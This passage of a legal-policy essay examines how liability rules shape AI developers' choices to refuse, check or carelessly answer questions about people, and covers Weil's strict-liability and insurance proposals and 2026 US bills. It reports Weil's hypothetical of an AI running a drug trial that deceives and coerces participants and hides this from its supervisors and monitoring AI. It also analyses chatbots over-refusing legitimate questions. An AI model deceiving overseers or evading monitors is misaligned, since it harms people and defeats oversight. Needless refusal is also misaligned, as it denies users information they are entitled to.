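A refusal is worth zero to both, so the developer refuses although society would benefit from the answer.

If the developer can check the answer against reliable sources for 0.05, and the check makes a falsehood ten times less likely, its expected legal cost falls from 0.40 to 0.04. The developer then gains 0.01 by answering, and society gains 0.93 after the cost of the check.

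In a third situation, the chatbot is much worse, with a damaging falsehood in 2% of its answers, but disclaimers have cut the chance of a lawsuit to one in ten thousand falsehoods. The developer expects to pay only 0.04 per unchecked answer, so it gains 0.06 from each one while society loses 1.00.

| Situation | Developer | Society | What the developer does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2% errors, no check | −0.30 | +0.80 | Refuses |
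| 0.02% errors after a check | +0.01 | +0.93 | Answers carefully |
| 2% errors, disclaimer, few lawsuits | +0.06 | −1.00 | Answers carelessly |

The careless developer could buy the same check, which would turn society's loss into a gain of 0.75. But its own gain would fall from 0.06 to about 0.05, so it has no reason to. The calculation assumes that the disclaimer prevents lawsuits without preventing any harm. If readers heeded the disclaimer enough to halve the harm, society would break even.

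What decides between the three outcomes is the developer's expected legal bill for each damaging falsehood, compared with what it earns and what a check costs. Write $b$ for the developer's benefit from an answer, $c$ for the cost of the check, $e$ and $e'$ for the error rates without and with the check, and $B$ for the expected bill per falsehood. The developer checks its answers if

$$\frac{c}{e - e'} < B < \frac{b - c}{e'}.$$

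With the error rates from the first two rows, this gives a range for the bill of about 28 to 250. Below 28, a check costs more than it saves, so the developer answers without checking. Above 250, even a checked answer is too risky, so the developer refuses to answer. The bill is 200 in the first two rows, which is twice the harm but still inside the range, and 2 in the third row.

If courts somehow made the bill equal to the harm, 100, the developer would check. This supports the second premise, but only because a cheap check exists. Without one, the developer would refuse, because its expected bill of 0.20 would cover all of the harm, while its benefit of 0.10 would be only a tenth of the value.

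Ramakrishnan objects to strict liability, under which a developer pays for harm however careful it was, mainly because general-purpose technologies create a lot of value that their makers never receive. Weil answers that the government should pay for such benefits directly, through grants, tax credits or prizes. That can work for medical research, but it is hard to imagine for answers about people, because no agency could know which true answers a chatbot would otherwise have refused to give.

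The cost of checking matters as much as the law does. If a check cost 0.09, no level of liability would lead the developer to check its answers, and rising liability would move it directly from answering without checking to not answering. If a check cost 0.01, the developer would check at any liability from about 6 to 450, even if courts set the level quite inaccurately within that range. Reducing the cost of checking may therefore improve accuracy more than a new liability rule would.

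### What lawsuits leave out

In the calculation, the developer pays nothing when its chatbot refuses to answer, however valuable the answer would have been. Real courts work in much the same way. A jury may hear from the football player who lost his career over a false accusation, but it won't hear from the employer who never learned about a real conviction because the chatbot wouldn't discuss criminal records.

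Rules that depend on what the company knew create a second distortion. Suppose a provider tests its chatbot on the names of 10,000 private people and finds false accusations against 50 of them. If it can't correct all 50 quickly, it has created evidence for 50 lawsuits. Ramakrishnan describes the same problem in litigation over toxic substances, where companies had reasons not to study their own products. A record of careful testing can help prove reasonable care, but it can also prove that the company knew of the danger, which can lead to punitive damages on top of compensation. He thinks the incentive not to test is worse in AI, because regulators require drug and car makers to test their products.

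American defamation law only partly discourages developers from staying ignorant of their chatbots' errors. In *Harte-Hanks v. Connaughton* (1989), the Supreme Court treated a newspaper's deliberate avoidance of the truth as evidence of actual malice. But failing to investigate is not enough, and a company that never tests its chatbot has usually not deliberately avoided learning any particular fact.

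A legal clinic at New York University filed a brief in the Walters case on how courts should judge fault. As the NYU Engelberg Center's *ChatGPT Might Tell the World You're a Criminal. Can You Sue?* explains, the clinic proposed requiring plaintiffs to show that the developer could have chosen a design with fewer hallucinations. Under this test, a company can't improve its legal position by staying ignorant.

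The system also favours certain victims. Private people have less to prove about fault than public figures do. But an American lawyer paid a share of the winnings will prefer a company like Wolf River, which can show a jury cancelled contracts, to a teacher who suspects that a chatbot lost her an interview. Politicians and activists have other ways to apply pressure, as Google's response to Senator Blackburn's letter showed. The doctor in Aachen, whom Google had turned away, eventually got a court order, which suggests that quick and inexpensive procedures reduce this inequality more than generous damages do.

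Companies also save money by fixing only the cases that somebody has complained about. Suppose a chatbot makes false accusations against 1,000 people, and ten of them find out and threaten to sue. Blocking those ten names eliminates nearly all of the company's expected legal costs but only 1% of the harm. The filters on Hood's name and on the clinic's job title fit this pattern.

Legal costs weigh more heavily on small developers, so a rule meant to restrain OpenAI and Google could protect them from competition. If a lawsuit costs $2 million to defend, a company that gives a billion answers a year pays $0.002 per answer, while one that gives a million pays $2. Volokh warned in 2023 that AI companies might be unable to buy liability insurance, and that the richest could cover their own losses while new competitors could not.

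The effect on open-weight developers, who let anyone download their models, is harder to predict. Once a copy is on someone else's computer, they can't add a filter, correct a false answer or see how often it appears. If courts held them responsible for those answers, many would stop releasing models. But victims may find it hard to prove which model was involved. Ramakrishnan points out that a company that runs its own model keeps logs, which make it easier for the victim of a cyberattack to trace it than if the attacker had used a downloaded copy. The need to prove causation can therefore give developers a reason to choose the riskier form of release.

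### Weil's proposal for catastrophic risks

Weil is mainly concerned about catastrophes, such as an AI system helping terrorists build a biological weapon. He argues in *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk* that existing American law falls short in two ways. Plaintiffs have to prove negligence, which is hard when nobody knows how to make the system safe. And the worst harms would bankrupt the company or leave no working court to hear the case, so the prospect of paying for them doesn't deter it.

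He proposes strict liability for certain AI harms, compulsory insurance with coverage that rises with a system's dangerous capabilities, and punitive damages for near misses. In his example, an AI system runs a clinical trial of a risky drug. When it can't recruit enough participants honestly, it deceives and coerces people, and hides this from its human supervisors and the AI that monitors it. A hundred participants each suffer harm worth $100,000.

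Ordinary compensation would be $10 million. But a system that deceives its supervisors might have done far worse. If the court found that deploying it carried a 0.2% risk of a catastrophe costing $1 trillion, the expected cost would be $2 billion, so Weil would let each participant also recover $20 million in punitive damages. The company would then pay for the risk before any catastrophe happened, while it still had money and a court still existed to collect it.

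That award is 200 times the compensation. In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), the US Supreme Court indicated that few punitive awards of ten times the compensation or more would be constitutional. Courts also reserve punitive damages for malice or recklessness. Weil acknowledges both obstacles and expects that legislators, rather than judges, would have to adopt his scheme.

Another difficulty is that the right award depends on the 0.2% risk estimate. If the true risk were 0.02%, the right award would be $2 million each, and no jury could confidently tell the two risks apart. Weil replies that every safety policy rests on some estimate of the risk, and that a jury has the advantage of having seen how the system failed. That is partly right, but a jury has to turn its estimate into a specific sum, whereas a regulator who requires a safety test only has to judge that the danger justifies the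 cost of the test.

The proposal also depends on near misses, and Weil concedes that it works badly if companies expect few of them. In a discussion below his summary, he also grants that liability could give companies strong reasons to eliminate these small incidents without doing much about the large risk. He would therefore award punitive damages only to the extent that precautions against the small harm would also have reduced the large one. The defamation cases suggest that this worry is realistic. OpenAI's name filter blocked the accusations most likely to bring a lawsuit but did not reduce the model's tendency to invent accusations.

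### The dispute over strict liability

Van der Merwe and colleagues accept that tort law can fill gaps but would choose regulation if they had to pick one. In his later article, Ramakrishnan criticises Weil's strict liability in particular and argues that negligence gives a company facing bankruptcy better incentives. He imagines a developer with assets of $5 billion whose model could cause $200 billion of damage. The first three columns of the table give his figures, and the last two follow from them.

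| Safety measures | Cost | Risk of catastrophe | Developer's total expected cost under strict liability | Expected harm to everyone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | $10 million | 1% | $60 million | $2 billion |
| Advanced | $50 million | 0.5% | $75 million | $1 billion |
| Comprehensive | $200 million | 0.1% | $205 million | $200 million |

The developer can't lose more than its $5 billion, so a 1% risk adds only $50 million to the expected cost of the basic measures. Under strict liability it chooses those measures, although the comprehensive ones would be far better for society. Under negligence, a developer that took reasonable care owes nothing. If courts regarded the advanced measures as reasonable care, the developer would choose them, because they would cost it $50 million, compared with $60 million for the basic measures and the liability risk.

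But if courts demanded the comprehensive measures, the developer would be better off keeping only the basic ones and risking bankruptcy. A negligence rule therefore helps only while reasonable care costs little compared with what the company can lose. Ramakrishnan considers the problem severe under both rules. He adds that a company already facing ruinous claims might take further risks in the hope of earning enough to survive.

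Weil and Ramakrishnan also disagree about whether negligence law covers the decision to release a dangerous system. Weil thinks it covers only the failure to take precautions, so a developer isn't negligent if no known precaution would have helped. Ramakrishnan cites a Pennsylvania decision, *Lance v. Wyeth* (2014), under which a drug company can be negligent for selling a drug that is too harmful for anyone to use. He found no AI developer that had argued in its defence that its model's dangerous behaviour was impossible to prevent. Developers instead claim to have taken reasonable precautions, as OpenAI did when it was sued by the parents of Adam Raine, a teenager who killed himself after talking to ChatGPT. The Walters ruling gives Weil some support, because the court refused to treat the release of ChatGPT as negligent in itself, though a court might well decide differently about a system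 that could kill people.

Ramakrishnan's broadest objection applies to every form of liability. He argues that society relies on AI companies to find out how dangerous their systems are, but the prospect of lawsuits gives them reasons not to investigate or not to disclose what they find. He concludes that the law must require developers to investigate and reduce these risks, supervised by independent experts or officials. Weil doubts that a regulator could write rules that make very capable AI safe, since nobody yet knows how to do that. He argues that only strict liability rewards companies for discovering new safety methods.

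### Why reputational harm is easier to price

Defamation avoids most of the difficulties of applying liability to catastrophes. A false accusation harms an identifiable person who is alive to sue, and paying damages for one accusation will not bankrupt Google. Such accusations are also frequent enough for companies and insurers to learn how much they cost, whereas nobody has comparable data on catastrophes. A court can check a chatbot's answer against the facts, but it has no similar way to settle how likely a disaster was if it never happened.

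Estimates of defamation damage are still far from exact, as the gap between Wolf River's claim and its documented losses shows. But a judge who puts the damage at twice its true value makes a much smaller mistake than one who misjudges a trillion-dollar risk by a factor of ten.

The harm from hate speech is harder to value in money than the harm from defamation because it is spread over a whole group, and usually no single member can show a measurable loss. Van der Merwe and colleagues make a similar point about election interference, which Weil agrees tort law can't handle. The incentive argument therefore applies to only part of the speech law that affects chatbots. For the rest, governments must rely on criminal law or on duties like those in the DSA.

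If defamation lawsuits got companies to fix the cause of chatbots' false accusations, that would be weak evidence for Weil's larger proposal, because few people doubt that companies respond to frequent, moderate and provable losses. Failure would be more informative. If lawsuits don't work when the victim is known and companies can afford the damages, they are unlikely to do better with risks that nobody has yet seen.

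### Correction duties and a defence for testing

A good reform would make careful answers more profitable than either refusing to answer or answering carelessly. One option is to require companies to correct false statements after they are notified. Under the theory of liability after notice in Volokh's *Large Libel Models?*, companies would in practice already need some procedure for handling complaints. A statute could make the duty clear and give private people the same procedure as senators. It would also make checking cheaper, because companies would start with the names and claims that victims had reported.

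The details of such a duty would determine whether companies corrected statements or blocked names. Under American copyright law, if a website removes someone's video, that person can object and ask for its return. Nobody can object on behalf of a chatbot's future users, so a company has little reason to resist a false complaint. The statute should therefore require the company to correct the statement and treat a block on a name as a temporary measure. It should also let the company reject a complaint if it gives reasons. The duty would have to fall on whoever operates the chatbot, since an open-weight developer can't change copies that others run.

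A defence for reasonable testing would protect a developer that had looked for false accusations, fixed what it reasonably could and kept records. In the calculation above, the careful developer gains only 0.01 per answer. If the cost of a lawsuit doubled to 40,000, it would lose 0.03 per answer and refuse to answer. With a complete defence for checked answers, it would gain 0.05 per answer whatever the size of the damages. This assumes the defence ends cases early, because a developer that needed a three-year trial to prove it would save little.

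Courts already have some basis for such a defence. *Catastrophic Liability* (2025) argues that voluntary AI standards carry legal force, because American judges ask what practice is reasonable, not just what is common. The legal scholar Nina Brown takes a related approach, according to a review in the law journal Jotwell. She thinks AI developers will almost never have the intent that courts look for in defamation cases, so she treats a defamatory chatbot as a defective product and asks which safeguards its maker should have added.

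The defence hurts victims, because a person defamed by a well-tested chatbot gets no damages. A fair version would keep the right to a correction. Companies might also run only the tests that courts expect, which is Weil's complaint about negligence in general. Ramakrishnan suggests higher damages for companies that failed to look for harm, failed to hire independent evaluators, or omitted a precaution a comparable developer used. These proposals are tentative and mainly for severe harms, but higher damages for not looking would also address the problem of deliberate ignorance in defamation.

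### Insurance and penalties for over-blocking

Under Weil's insurance requirement, a developer could deploy a dangerous system only if an insurer agreed to cover it or the developer raised enough capital to cover itself. The insurer would examine the system beforehand and charge more for a riskier one, which could help when executives underestimate the risk. Insurance would also spread the cost of a rare, large defamation judgment, which matters most to small companies.

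But an insurer pays for false answers and earns nothing from true ones, so it has even less reason than the developer to tolerate a risky but useful answer. It might make a name filter a condition of cover. Insurers also have very little data for setting prices because there have been so few American cases, and cautious insurers charge more when they are unsure.

Penalties for over-blocking would address refusals directly. Suppose the check costs 0.07 instead of 0.05. A checked answer then loses the developer 0.01, so the developer refuses and society forgoes a gain of 0.91. A penalty of 0.02 per needless refusal would make a checked answer cheaper than refusing. But if the developer had no way to check, a penalty of more than 0.30 could make an unchecked answer cheaper than refusing, so heavy penalties would encourage carelessness.

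Penalties for refusing harmless requests would be very hard to administer. Researchers don't agree on which requests are harmless or what counts as a refusal, and an official who could fine companies for declining to discuss certain subjects would have considerable power over political speech. In the United States, companies would object that the government was forcing them to speak, which the First Amendment generally forbids. A more modest and probably more workable rule would require companies to tell users when a chatbot has withheld something and to publish how often this happens. Customers and researchers could then at least see a harm that lawsuits don't address.

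### American proposals on developer liability

In the autumn of 2026 the Trump administration backed liability as an alternative to new safety rules. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and David Sacks, the former White House adviser on AI, argue that existing liability laws would work better than new regulation, according to *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue* (Eastland, 2026). The legal experts it cites doubt that those laws are strong enough. *Trump's AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports a warning from Weil, one of the sceptics, that AI agents, which carry out tasks on their own, could do things that would be crimes if a human did them, with nobody liable.

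Members of Congress have proposed different liability standards. *AI firms should be held liable for their models' actions, lawmakers say* (Graham, 2026) describes a bill from Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy that would make operators and developers of AI agents civilly and criminally liable for hacking. Stanciuc reports that developers would be liable if they failed to put reasonable limits on their models' hacking skills. Representative Lori Trahan's draft CLAIM Act would go further by making it easier for outsiders to sue when an agent harms them and by holding the developer responsible even if it had taken reasonable care (Wu, 2026, *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*).

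Two broader proposals borrow from product liability. The AI LEAD Act would let individuals and state attorneys general sue developers under federal law for defective design or failure to warn (Barnes & Thornburg, *New Federal Legislation Proposes Product Liability Standards for AI Systems*, 2025). A deployer could ask the court to dismiss it from the case if the developer was available and able to pay. This would relieve a business like the cosmetic clinic in Hamm and place liability on the developer, which can change the model. The same firm's *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes to AI Liability* describes a draft that combines negligence and strict liability claims with limits on states' own AI rules.

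Senator Cynthia Lummis's RISE Act would instead leave doctors, lawyers and financial advisers responsible for checking what an AI tool tells them, according to PYMNTS, while requiring developers to publish specifications of their models. This makes sense where the professional can easily check the output, as a lawyer can by looking up a case before citing it. It would help the football player less, because no professional checks what the chatbot tells other users about him.

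European politicians are also reconsidering AI liability. In *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026), Brando Benifei, a member of the European Parliament, discusses the gaps left when the EU withdrew its proposed AI Liability Directive.

The American proposals of October 2026 respond mainly to agents that break into computer systems. Strict liability is easier to defend for those agents than for answers about people. If a developer makes its model worse at breaking into other people's computers, security researchers lose something useful, but most users lose nothing. Voters, employers and journalists need information about real people, and they lose some of it when a model is reluctant to discuss them. If Congress applied Trahan's standard to ordinary answers without a defence for testing, developers that could not easily check facts would probably make their models refuse more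 questions about people.
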